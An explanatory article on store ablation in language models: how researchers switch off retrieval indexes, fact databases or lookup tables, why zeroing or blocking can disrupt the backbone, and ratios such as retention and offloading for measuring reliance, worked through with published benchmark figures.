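# Ablating an external knowledge store: measuring how much a language model relies on it, and how a model comes to bypass it

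## The two places an answer can come from

Some language models read part of their knowledge from a store, a component outside their main network such as an index of documents, a database of facts, or a very large lookup table. The rest of the model is the backbone, which still runs when the store is switched off. In a store ablation, researchers remove or corrupt what the store returns, leave the backbone unchanged, and measure the effect, usually as a fall in accuracy on factual questions. A large fall is the usual evidence that a model relies on its store. This evidence must be interpreted carefully, because the backbone can also hold facts, often the same ones as the store.

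### Facts in the weights

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It takes the tokens so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The computation runs through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token (the token's hidden state) and turns it into a new list, in a way that the model's weights determine. Training sets those weights. It runs the model over a great deal of text and adjusts them, a little at a time, to reduce the loss

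$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

which is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token $x_t$ that actually came next.

If the training text contains "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" and many variants of it, training adjusts the weights to make "August" more likely after "Napoleon was born on", because this lowers the loss. Eventually the model can answer "When was Napoleon born?" from the question alone. The fact is in the weights only in the sense that, taken together, they produce the right continuation, since there is no record with the date written in it.

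How the network does this is still partly conjecture. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) summarise the leading hypothesis, which is that the first half of each layer's feed-forward part detects a pattern in the hidden state and the second half adds the information that goes with that pattern. They also reprint an example of a network processing the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first three layers the hidden state at "Wales" represents the country, in the next two a royal title, and only at the sixth Diana herself. The network has to repeat this computation every time the name comes up.

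Parametric knowledge is the usual name for facts that the backbone can produce from its own trained weights, without the store. The standard test for it is closed-book question answering, in which the model gets a question and nothing else. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the test under that name, using models of up to about 11 billion parameters. Scores on such tests rise with model size. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), ordinary models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters scored 12.5, 20.8 and 34.7% on LAMA, a set of factual prompts. Models of the same sizes trained on anonymised text scored 0.7, 1.2 and 3.9%, so even a larger model evidently needs training text that contains the facts.

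### How a model reads a store

A lookup is one read from the store. Lookups work quite differently across designs, as the Napoleon question shows.

**A document index.** Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used Wikipedia as the store, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. An encoder network turns every passage $z$ into a vector $\mathbf{d}(z)$ in advance. When the question $x$ arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector $\mathbf{q}(x)$, and the retriever scores each passage by how well the two vectors line up:

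$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right).$$

The system keeps the best few passages (five or ten in training), joins each one to the question, and has the backbone compute an answer $y$ from each pair. It then adds up the results, weighted by the retriever's scores:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Simpler systems skip the weighting. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) ran an off-the-shelf search over Wikipedia and added the retrieved text to the question.

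If one of the passages gives Napoleon's date of birth, the backbone can copy it from the input, but it can also still answer from its weights. The output doesn't show which source it used. Lewis and colleagues found signs of both. On Natural Questions, a standard question set, their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. The source can also change within a single phrase. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage strongly influenced the first token of the title "The Sun Also Rises", but after that token it hardly mattered which passage the model was given. The same backbone with no store also completed the title when given only "The Sun".

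**A fact database.** Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built a store of 54.6 million facts, each in the form (entity, relation) → value. Their model writes its own queries. It begins "Napoleon was born on", then produces a special token that opens a lookup, then the entity "Napoleon" and the relation "Birth Date", then a token that calls the database. A program outside the network finds the closest matching entry, rejects the match if the similarity is too low, and inserts the value "August 15, 1769" into the text. The model carries on writing from there. Since the query is plain text, anyone can inspect what the model asked for and what came back, including the cases where nothing did. (Zhao and colleagues also left the returned values out of the training loss, to discourage the backbone from memorising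 them.)

Engram, the design that Cheng and colleagues propose, looks up learned vectors in a very large table, without using passages or queries. At each position in the text, it takes the last two tokens and the last three, after merging trivial variants such as capitals and lower case. A hash function, a fixed arithmetic recipe, turns each of these sequences into row numbers in the table. If every word of the Napoleon question is one token, then at "born" the row numbers come from "napoleon born" and "was napoleon born". The same sequence always leads to the same rows, whatever the surrounding text. The module joins the vectors in those rows into one vector $\mathbf{e}_t$.

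A fixed address is fast but blind to context. The same phrase can mean different things, and unrelated phrases can land on the same row by accident. Engram therefore puts a gate between table and backbone, a learned number that sets how strongly the store's output enters the computation:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}_t)^\top\, \text{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{W}_K \mathbf{e}_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

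The hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the backbone's representation of the text so far, $\mathbf{W}_K$ is a learned matrix, $d$ is the length of the hidden state, RMSNorm rescales both vectors, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The module scales the retrieved vector by $\alpha_t$ and adds it to the hidden state after a small smoothing step. The gate $\alpha_t$ is high when the vector fits the context and falls towards zero when it doesn't, so a vector that fits poorly has little effect on the backbone. Cheng and colleagues plotted the gate over sample texts and found that it was high at the ends of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way".

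No row of this table contains the text "August 15, 1769". If the table helps with Napoleon's birth date, it does so by shifting the hidden state so that later layers assign a higher probability to the right date. The rows are also parameters, trained by the same process as the rest of the network, and they account for 5.7 billion of the parameters in the 26.7-billion-parameter version of Engram. Cheng and colleagues therefore call the table's contents parametric knowledge, whereas Lewis and colleagues call their index non-parametric memory. For an ablation, the more useful distinction is between the backbone and anything a researcher can switch off while the backbone keeps running. "External" therefore means outside the backbone, whether or not the store consists of trained parameters.

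Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory in Large Language Models* that researchers don't agree even on whether to call retrieved passages external memory or contextual memory. Contextual memory is whatever the model holds in its prompt and working state. Both labels fit, since the passage comes from an index and then sits in the prompt.

### Why the source of an answer matters

People often want a store because they can change it. Correcting a date in a fact database takes one edit, while correcting it in the weights takes further training or direct edits to the network with side effects that are hard to predict. A database also makes it easier to delete facts and to restrict what a model can talk about. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain's customer service agent, which should not answer questions about prescription medicine or real estate law.

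All of this works only to the extent that the model gets the fact from the store. A model bypasses the store when it answers from parametric knowledge even though the store is available and holds the answer. Someone can then correct Napoleon's entry and see no change in the answer, or delete the entry and find that the model still gives the date.

Lewis and colleagues ran a test in which the answers followed the store. They chose 82 world leaders whose positions had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, built an index from each date's Wikipedia, and asked the same trained model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong index for the year, the figures were 12% and 4%. Replacing the index thus updated most of the model's answers about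 these offices without retraining. The few correct answers it gave with the wrong index could have come from the weights or from passages that mention a predecessor or a candidate, and the test doesn't show which.

### Lesions

Ablation came to machine learning from neuroscience. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains the reasoning behind lesion studies. If damage to a brain region leads to a deficit in some behaviour, researchers infer that the region helps to produce that behaviour. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied the method to two image-recognition networks, to look for a similar internal organisation and to see whether the damaged networks could recover with further training.

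The word "ablation" is now also used for a different practice. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) observes that many ablation studies in deep learning aim to justify a design by showing that a new module brings a measurable gain. A lesion instead disables part of a finished network to find out what that part does. A store ablation is a lesion in this sense, whether it blanks the store's output, scrambles it or replaces it with something irrelevant.

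In *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) ran an early example of this kind of ablation, which they called "memory lesions". They added 10 or 20 blank tokens to the start of a translation network's input. The network could write to and read from these tokens while it processed a sentence, so they served as scratch space rather than a store of facts. On German-to-English translation, the plain network scored 24.65 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation), compared with 25.07 for the network with 10 memory tokens and 25.58 for the one with 20.

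Burtsev and colleagues considered two explanations for this gain. The trained network might use the memory, or the memory might only have improved training, in which case the network would no longer need it. To find out, they removed the memory tokens from the two trained networks. The score fell from 25.07 to 11.75 in one and from 25.58 to 3.87 in the other, so both still needed the memory.

In the same experiment, however, giving the 10-token network 30 tokens lowered its score to 7.87, which is lower than with no memory at all. Since adding tokens takes nothing away from the network, at least some of this drop must come from running it under conditions absent from its training. Some of the drop from removing memory may have the same cause.

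### Reading, dependence and benefit

Three claims about a store are easily confused, and each needs its own evidence: that the model reads the store, that its answers depend on the store, and that the store makes the model better. A model reads the store when the store's output enters the backbone's computation. An answer depends on the store if different output from the store would have changed the answer or made it worse. The store benefits the model if the model does better than a matched storeless model, one of comparable size and training data that never had a store.

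*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes a system that had retrieved passages in its prompt but depended little on them. The system retrieved Wikipedia passages and wrote paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and it topped the task's public leaderboard. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, the answers' score on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference text, fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. They also show that ROUGE-L is a poor guide to the quality of long answers, so the human comparison counts for more. Judges preferred the answers written from proper passages by 40% to 33% in one setting, but preferred those written from random passages by 37% to 31% in another; the rest were ties. Part of the explanation seems to be that at least 81% of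 the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so the backbone had little need for the retrieved passages.

That result comes from one system and one dataset. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) compared answers written with and without documents and found that relevant documents changed the answers more than random ones did. This is evidence that the answers depend on the documents, though an answer can change without improving.

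A model can also depend on its memory much more than it benefits from it. In the translation experiment, removing 20 memory tokens lowered the score by almost 22 points, but the network with those tokens had scored less than one point higher than the plain network. The fact database of Zhao and colleagues shows the same pattern on T-REx, a test of short factual completions. Their 382-million-parameter model scored 58.1% with the database and 38.5% without it, a drop of 19.6 points. A standard model of the same size, trained on the same text without lookups, scored 52.0%. The database therefore improved the score by 6.1 points, and treating the drop as the benefit would overstate it about threefold.

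The remaining difference, between 38.5% and 52.0%, probably reflects offloading, meaning that the backbone holds fewer facts than a matched storeless model because the store holds them. Some of it could also be damage from unfamiliar conditions, as in the translation network. Even so, the backbone could complete 38.5% of the statements with the database switched off, although its training was designed to leave facts to the database.

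## Ways to switch a store off

An ablation can break a lookup at any stage: the query or address, the match, the returned content, or the gate that lets that content into the backbone. Each break gives the backbone a different input, and the same trained model can lose much more accuracy from one break than from another.

In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained small networks on invented facts. Each network had a memory made of 128 small expert networks and a router that chose which of them to use. The trained networks recalled 99.8% of the facts. Setting the memory's output to zero cut recall to 33%, zeroing the experts instead cut it to 2%, and zeroing only the router cut it to 1.3%. The backbone could evidently answer a third of the questions without the memory, so the further fall to 2% can't come from losing knowledge that only the memory held. A researcher who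 had tried only the last two interventions would have concluded that the backbone held almost no facts.

### Blocking the lookup

The simplest way is to forbid lookups. With a document index, the researcher gives the backbone the question without any passages. With a fact database like that of Zhao and colleagues, the researcher can stop the model from producing the token that opens a lookup. The backbone then has to continue "Napoleon was born on" by itself. If it writes the right date, the date came from its weights. If it writes a wrong date, the right one may be missing from its weights, or it may be there but the backbone fails to produce it because its training text had a lookup call at this point.

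A second option is to leave lookups on but have them return nothing. The database of Zhao and colleagues already rejects any match with a similarity below 0.6, and if it were empty, every lookup would return nothing. The backbone's context would then contain its own query, "Napoleon" and "Birth Date", with no value after it. The query restates the question in a structured form, which might help the backbone recall the answer. But the training text paired calls with values, so an empty call is probably unfamiliar too.

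Deleting one entry is different from emptying the store, because the search can return a neighbouring entry instead. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) deleted entries from the store of a model of this kind and tested it with retrieval off and on. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 cases. With retrieval on, it did so 13.6% of the time on databases they had filled with decoys leading to the same answer by another route. A test that deletes an entry but leaves retrieval on therefore measures redundancy in the store as well as knowledge in the backbone.

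### Replacing what comes back

When the store returns vectors, a common choice is to set them to zero. In Engram, the lookup table of Cheng and colleagues, the effect is easy to trace. What the gate scales is $\mathbf{W}_V \mathbf{e}_t$, the retrieved vector multiplied by a learned matrix. If $\mathbf{e}_t = \mathbf{0}$, the gate's formula gives $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, but the gate has nothing to scale:

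$$0.5 \cdot \mathbf{W}_V \mathbf{0} = \mathbf{0}.$$

Zeroing the vectors at every position lets the hidden state pass through as if the module weren't there. The researcher needs to zero every position because the smoothing step also uses the values from three, six and nine tokens earlier.

Closing the gate (setting $\alpha_t = 0$) has the same effect in Engram as zeroing the retrieved vector. The 27-billion-parameter version computes eight gates for every token, four in each of two layers, and all eight have to be closed. In other designs the two interventions can have different effects. If a model blends the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ with the store's vector $\mathbf{m}$ as $(1-g)\mathbf{h} + g\mathbf{m}$, with $g = 0.5$, zeroing $\mathbf{m}$ cuts the hidden state in half, while setting $g = 0$ leaves it intact, so closing the gate disturbs the model less. Training also partly prepares the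 backbone for a closed gate, because the gate was already near zero wherever the retrieved vector didn't fit, though not throughout whole texts.

Replacing a store's vectors with zeros often removes more than the facts. If all the vectors in a table share a component, the later layers have adapted to it, and zeroing removes it too. Mean ablation, which replaces each vector with the average over many inputs, keeps the shared component. So does resampling, which inserts the vector that the store returned for another, randomly chosen input. Passages can't be averaged, so for a document index the nearest equivalent is to insert a passage retrieved for another question.

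Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, tested how much this choice matters, using video models with a memory of earlier frames. They changed only the value that the model read from memory and left the query, the selected locations and the weights as they were. For each substitute value $v$ they computed how much of the memory's benefit survived:

$$\rho(v) = \frac{S(v) - S_0}{S(v_{\text{corr}}) - S_0}.$$

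Here $S(v)$ is the model's performance with the substitute, $S(v_{\text{corr}})$ its performance with the correct memory, and $S_0$ its performance with no memory content. On one dataset of filmed human activity, the average of memories from training recovered essentially all of the benefit, although it contained nothing about the scene, while zero and random vectors did not. When Tiwari and colleagues gradually moved the substitute away from anything the memory had returned in training, recovery fell from 102% to 1%. It seems that the model needed a vector like those the memory returned in training, and that the vector's specific content hardly mattered.

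By contrast, the same procedure showed that SAM 2, a model that tracks an object through a video, does depend on the content of its memory. Its score on one benchmark was 0.926 with the correct memory, 0.182 with the memory of another object and 0.126 with an average-like prototype. For both kinds of model, comparing memory on with memory off would have shown only that memory helps. These are video models, and there is no reason to expect the figures to carry over to stores of facts, but an on/off comparison is ambiguous in the same way there.

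The choice of donor also matters. In a Minecraft model, a wrong memory from the same journey recovered 94.1% of the benefit, and one from a different journey and landscape recovered 43.7%. A substitute from a similar input still carries information about the right memory. For the Napoleon question, a passage about Josephine might mention the date, so substituting it would be a poor way to switch the store off.

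### Random entries and broken addresses

Returning random entries keeps the backbone's input in its usual format but makes the content useless. In *LM-CORE*, Kaur, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) gave their model random facts from its database, and its accuracy fell to about the level of the base model. Shuffling real entries is better than inventing noise, because the backbone still receives text or vectors of a familiar kind. In a gated design, though, the gate value may fall when a shuffled vector doesn't fit the context, and the model then partly switches the store off by itself.

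The way the entries are shuffled affects what the test measures. If a query for Napoleon's date of birth returns the name of a lake, the backbone is unlikely to use it. If the query returns somebody else's date of birth, the backbone may copy it. The experiment then becomes a test of false entries, which measures whether the answer follows the store.

Disabling the addressing leaves every entry in place but breaks the lookup that finds it. In a document index, the researcher can scramble the question's vector before the search. In a hashed table, the researcher can change the hash function so that "napoleon born" retrieves rows trained for other phrases. Niu's zeroed router is another example. If performance collapses after such an intervention, this shows that the contents are useless without the right address. But the backbone may also be receiving wrong content, so the collapse is little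 evidence of how the backbone would perform with no content at all.

### How much of the drop is disruption

All of these interventions have the same weakness as the memory lesions in the translation network. The backbone was not trained with the store ablated, so part of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar state. Cheng and colleagues call this a training-inference inconsistency. They expected it to add noise on complex tasks that mix several abilities, so they concentrated on factual questions, which suffered most, and reading comprehension, which suffered least.

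Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they switch off parts of a network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two reasons why performance falls. The first is deletion, the loss of information the component carried about the input, and only this part of the drop measures how much the component mattered. The second, which they call spoofing, happens when the replacement value inserts information of its own. It can make the network treat the input as a different input, or it can contradict what the rest of the network has computed and produce internal states that never occurred in training.

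Their remedy is to use the constant that does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $x$, and $M(x; a)$ its prediction with the component fixed at the value $a$, the optimal ablation uses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Since $a^*$ is the same for every input, it carries no information about any one of them. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can do less damage than the best constant. Nor can resampling: its expected damage is an average over many fixed values, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. Whatever extra damage these methods do is therefore spoofing.

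Li and Janson compared ablation methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as replacing with the mean, so zeroing overstated the importance of a typical component about ninefold. They tested attention heads and feed-forward blocks on a single task, and the ratios for a store could be quite different. Still, the mean came closer to optimal ablation than zeroing did, which is a reason to prefer it when it is practical to run only one of them.

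For a table like Engram, optimal ablation would mean learning one fixed vector to replace everything the table returns. The search may not find the best vector, though. Tiwari and colleagues also fitted a single constant to their training data, and on the activity videos it recovered less of the benefit than the plain average did. A fitted constant can also inflate the score when answers repeat. If half the questions in a test have the answer "Paris", a constant that pushes the model towards "Paris" will score well without using any information about the questions, so the answers in the test should vary.

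Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, reach a similar view using a related technique, activation patching. A researcher corrupts the prompt, restores one component to the value it had with the clean prompt, and checks whether the right answer returns. Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting the prompt by adding random noise to the key words with swapping those words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On factual questions, the largest effects were two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

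To see why, Zhang and Nanda looked at attention heads that copy the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. On clean sentences, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. A swap kept this pattern but exchanged the two names. Noise split the attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21, so it disturbed the mechanism as well as removing information. On some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave sharper effects than noise. Zhang and Nanda extend their concern about noise to ablations in general and recommend replacements of a kind the model has processed before, though they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

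Disruption is most misleading when the ablated score is close to zero. With the database off, Zhao and colleagues' model completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements, but Raeesi and Roed found a rate of 0.11% for a model of the same design. Much of the difference could come from the tests. T-REx counts an answer as right if it appears among the model's first five words, and a statement such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" leaves few plausible endings. But a model that gets a direct question with retrieval off may also fail to write a sensible answer. The 0.11% rate could therefore occur if the backbone held none of the facts, or if it held some but could not express them.

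### Retraining without the store

Training a matched model without the store avoids testing a model under conditions it wasn't trained for. But the new model can put facts in its weights throughout training, so comparing it with the original measures how much the store helps, not how much the original model relies on it.

In Niu's networks, the two measures gave very different results. A version trained without any memory recalled 99.8% of the facts, exactly as many as the version with memory, so by this measure the memory brought no benefit. But removing the memory's output from the finished network lowered recall by about 66 points.

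The two measures can also give similar results. On FactScore, which checks the individual claims in biographies that a model writes, Zhao and colleagues' model scored 31.9% with the database and 12.8% without it, a drop of 19.1 points. The standard model scored 14.0%, so the benefit was 17.9 points. The two figures are probably close because a model of this size learns few such biographical details from its training text, whether or not it was trained with a store.

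One compromise is to train the finished model a little longer with the store off, until it adapts. This works only if the extra text doesn't contain the facts in the test, because the backbone can otherwise learn them during this training.

### One question under several interventions

The table gives the expected results for the sentence "Napoleon was born on" with two imaginary backbones, one that holds the date in its weights and one that doesn't. The store is a fact database for the text-based interventions and a lookup table for the vector-based ones.

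| Intervention | What the backbone receives | If it holds the date | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "August 15, 1769", or the usual vectors | Right date | Right date from the database; from the table, only if its vectors help enough |
| Lookups forbidden | Nothing | Right date | A wrong date, or a place |
| Empty return | Its own query and no value | Right date, unless the empty call derails the text | A wrong date, or text that skips the date |
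| Unrelated entry | The name of a lake | Right date if it ignores the entry | A wrong date, or nonsense |
| Another person's entry | "February 12, 1809" | Either date | Usually "February 12, 1809" |
| Vectors set to zero | An unchanged hidden state | Right date, unless later layers need the usual vectors | A wrong date |
| Vectors set to the average | A typical vector with no specific content | Right date, with less risk of disruption | A wrong date |

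A right answer under ablation is much more informative than a wrong one. No model would produce August 15, 1769 by chance, so a backbone that writes it without the store must hold it, however crude the intervention. A wrong date can come from a backbone that lacks the fact or from one that holds it but whose recall the intervention disrupted. When answers are easy to guess, such as the profession of an Indian celebrity, even a right one proves little unless the researcher knows how often a guess would succeed.

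### A protocol

A store ablation that guards against these errors needs little extra work:

1. Run at least two interventions that fail in different ways, such as forbidding lookups and returning unrelated entries, or zeroing the vectors and replacing them with their average. None of them should leak the answer. If they disagree, the highest score is the best estimate of what the backbone can do, because the lower ones include more disruption.

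2. Run a control task that should not need the store, under the same intervention. A good one puts a paragraph with Napoleon's date of birth in the prompt and asks for the date, so that the backbone only has to find it and write it down. If accuracy falls here too, the ablation has damaged more than access to facts. Zhao and colleagues used five language-understanding tasks to check that their training had not harmed general ability, and the same tasks would serve with the database off. The loss on a control task is a warning about disruption and not an amount to subtract, since the disruption may be worse on factual questions.

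3. Where the store has separate parts, damage the wrong part as well. When Niu suppressed the expert that held a fact, recall fell to 16.9% on average. Suppressing other experts left it at 100%, and suppressing random ones at 98.8%. Damage of the same kind elsewhere in the memory was nearly harmless, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation for the fall.

4. Read the outputs. Count how many contain an answer of the right type (for Napoleon, a date), and how many are empty, repetitive or stuck in an unfinished lookup call. Then measure the model's loss on ordinary text that contains few facts. A fluent wrong date suggests that the backbone lacks the fact, whereas a broken sentence suggests only that the intervention broke the model.

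## Turning the accuracy drop into a measure of reliance

An ablation produces two scores, one with the store on and one with it off. The gap between them depends on how good the store is, on how easy the answers are to guess, and on how much an ordinary model would have learned anyway, so a drop of 20 points can mean quite different things. Separating these influences takes four numbers, all from the same questions and the same scoring rule:

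- $A$ is the accuracy with the store on.
- $R$ is the residual accuracy, with the store ablated.
- $B$ is the accuracy of a matched storeless model.
- $C$ is the guessing floor, the accuracy of a model that can read the question and write a sensible answer but knows none of the facts.

### Three measures

The four numbers combine into three ratios:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{R}{A} \qquad \text{share lost} = \frac{A-R}{A-C} \qquad \text{offloading} = \frac{B-R}{B-C}$$

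Retention is useful for someone who wants to know how well the model will work if the database goes down. At 66% retention, the model gives about two right answers without the database for every three it gave with it.

Retention overstates what a model knows without its store because it includes correct guesses. Suppose a model scores 90% on yes-or-no questions with its store and 50% without it. Retention is $50/90$, or 56%, although the model without its store does no better than chance. The share lost corrects for this by measuring both scores from the floor, the score expected from guessing. Here it is $(90-50)/(90-50)$, or 100%. If the floor is zero, the share lost is one minus retention.

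Offloading compares the backbone's accuracy without its store to that of a model that never had one. A value of 0 means the two are equally accurate, 1 means the backbone is at chance, and a negative value means the backbone is more accurate. This is the relevant measure for someone who wants to remove facts by deleting their database entries.

$A$ doesn't appear in the formula for offloading, and this is why the drop can't stand in for it. The drop has two parts:

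$$A - R = (A - B) + (B - R).$$

The first part is the benefit of the store, and the second is what the backbone has lost relative to an ordinary model. A better database raises the first part without changing any weights. If better entries raised $A$ from 30% to 60% while $R$ stayed at 15%, retention would fall from 50% to 25% even though the backbone had not changed. In Niu's small networks, the store gave no benefit, so the whole drop came from the second part.

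All three measures depend on $R$ being correct. If the ablation also disrupts the backbone, $R$ is too low, which makes retention too low and both the share lost and offloading too high.

### Nearly the same drop on two benchmarks

The 382-million-parameter model of Zhao and colleagues shows how far the measures can diverge. It lost almost as many points on FactScore, the biography test, as on the short completions of T-REx. With the standard model supplying $B$ and the floor set to zero for now, the ratios are:

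| | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| $A$, $R$ and $B$ | 31.9%, 12.8% and 14.0% | 58.1%, 38.5% and 52.0% |
| Drop, $A-R$ | 19.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Retention, $R/A$ | 40% | 66% |
| Share lost | 60% | 34% |
| Offloading, $(B-R)/B$ | 9% | 26% |

(The ratios in this table and below are simple arithmetic on published scores, not figures that the papers report.)

Going by retention, the model relies on its database more heavily for biographies than for short completions. Yet the biographies give the weaker evidence that facts have left the weights. Splitting the two drops shows why:

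$$\text{FactScore: } 19.1 = 17.9 + 1.2 \qquad\qquad \text{T-REx: } 19.6 = 6.1 + 13.5$$

On FactScore, almost all of the drop is benefit from the database. The standard model had learned little of what FactScore tests, so the backbone of the model with the database could not have learned much less. On T-REx, the standard model had learned a good deal, and the model with the database had learned noticeably less.

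Zhao and colleagues write in their appendix that the drop supports their main claim, that the model "does not memorize factual answers but retrieves them externally". Their scores support a weaker claim, because on T-REx the backbone alone still gives about three quarters as many right answers as an ordinary model of its size. They are more cautious in the main text, where they call the evidence preliminary and concede that some knowledge remains in the weights.

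They also ran the ablation on three smaller models, and these change the picture for FactScore.

| Test | Model | $A$ | $R$ | $B$ | Retention | Offloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | GPT-2 type, 124M | 20.6 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 72% | −39% |
| | LLaMA type, 176M | 30.6 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 37% | −12% |
| | GPT-2 type, 355M | 23.9 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 44% | 28% |
| | LLaMA type, 382M | 31.9 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 40% | 9% |
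| T-REx | GPT-2 type, 124M | 54.6 | 32.0 | 41.2 | 59% | 22% |
| | LLaMA type, 176M | 54.1 | 34.9 | 46.3 | 65% | 25% |
| | GPT-2 type, 355M | 58.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 | 62% | 19% |
| | LLaMA type, 382M | 58.1 | 38.5 | 52.0 | 66% | 26% |

On T-REx, offloading is between 19% and 26% in all four models. On FactScore, it ranges from −39% to 28%, and the average gap between $B$ and $R$ is almost exactly zero. With the database off, the two smallest models wrote more accurate biographies than the standard model did. This is weak evidence that training with a database put extra facts into their weights, because FactScore measures the share of a model's claims that are true, and the model chooses which claims to make. A change in style can therefore change the score without any change in knowledge. Much of the variation could also be noise.

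How Zhao and colleagues switched off the database may matter too. They report in the appendix that they disabled access, but not how. If they forbade lookups, the backbone ran under the same conditions in both tests, but if they allowed lookups and made every match fail, the conditions were quite different. In biographies, a failed match puts the word "unknown" where the value should be, which the model never saw in training. They had also raised the probability of the tokens that make up a lookup, so a biography could fill up with "unknown". On T-REx, the model just continues the sentence without a lookup after a failed match. If they made every match fail, the residual score on FactScore would therefore be less trustworthy than the one on T-REx.

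$B$ also depends on how much computation the standard models were given. They had the same size and training text as the other models, but the lookups written into the other models' text made it longer, and the 382-million-parameter model took about 1.7 times as much computation to train as its standard counterpart. A standard model trained with equal computation might have memorised more, which would make the measured offloading higher.

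In *Co-LMLM*, a successor to this design, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) again trained a standard model at each size. For their main comparison, they built the database only from text that the standard model had also trained on. This makes $B$ a fair baseline, because the standard model had a chance to learn everything in the database. They also report that their 360-million-parameter model does about as well as GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, on a test of short factual questions. This value of $A$ is striking, but $A$ alone doesn't measure reliance, since a model could reach it whether its backbone held many facts or hardly any.

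### The guessing floor

Setting $C$ to zero was a convenience, and how much harm it does depends on the test.

Allowing for a floor probably makes little difference on T-REx. The test comes from LAMA, on which the models trained on anonymised text in *Knowledgeless Language Models* scored at most 3.9%. With a floor of 4%, offloading in the 382-million-parameter model rises from 26% to 28%. The true floor could be higher, because Zhao and colleagues accept an answer anywhere in the first five words, which gives a guess several chances to be right. But even with an implausible floor of 20%, offloading would be 42%, far too low for a backbone without facts.

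The scoring rule affects the measured benefit of the database as well as the floor. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues also counted how often the first token was right. By that rule, their model scored 34.6% with the database and the standard model scored 34.5%, a benefit of 0.1 points instead of 6.1. The values of $A$, $R$ and $B$ in a formula are therefore comparable only if they come from the same scoring rule.

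Names often help a model guess correctly. Kaur and colleagues mention that BERT, an early language model, will predict that someone with an Italian-sounding name was born in Italy. They tested several models on a version of LAMA that leaves out questions where a name gives away the answer. RoBERTa-base, a similar network with no store, fell from 20.46% to 13.66%. Their own model, which starts from RoBERTa-base and reads facts from a database, rose slightly to 44.75%. So a fair part of RoBERTa's apparent knowledge seems to have been guesswork from names, and a residual score will include the same kind of guesswork.

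The floor could completely change the result on FactScore. Zhao and colleagues give no floor for it, but their sample outputs suggest that it isn't zero. When asked about the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter standard model described an album by a Japanese singer, and the 176-million-parameter one described an ancient settlement in Japan. Neither model appears to have learned anything about him, but both outputs involved Japan. If a model had also happened to guess "footballer", its biography would have contained several true claims, even if it had learned nothing about him.

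The offloading estimate for FactScore is $1.2/(14.0 - C)$, and it moves a great deal with $C$:

| Assumed floor on FactScore | Share lost | Offloading |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 9% |
| 5% | 71% | 13% |
| 10% | 87% | 30% |
| 12% | 96% | 60% |
| 12.8% | 100% | 100% |

If the floor were 12.8%, the test would detect no knowledge in the backbone and only 1.2 points' worth in the standard model. So the low offloading on FactScore isn't evidence that the facts stayed in the weights either, because the standard model had learned too few of them for the test to show whether offloading occurred. A test of offloading needs questions on which $B$ is well above $C$, which in practice means facts that appear often enough in the training text for an ordinary model of that size to learn them.

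One simple way to measure the floor is to replace the names in the questions with invented names from the same country, run the storeless model, and score its answers against the facts about the real people. The score would be close to zero for "Napoleon was born on" and could be well over half for questions about nationality. Another simple way is to always give the most common answer for each relation. This needs no model, but it misses whatever a model can infer from the rest of the sentence. Either way, the floor should be measured on the same questions as the other three scores, since even a small change in the mix of dates and nationalities can shift it.

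### An early claim of exclusive reliance

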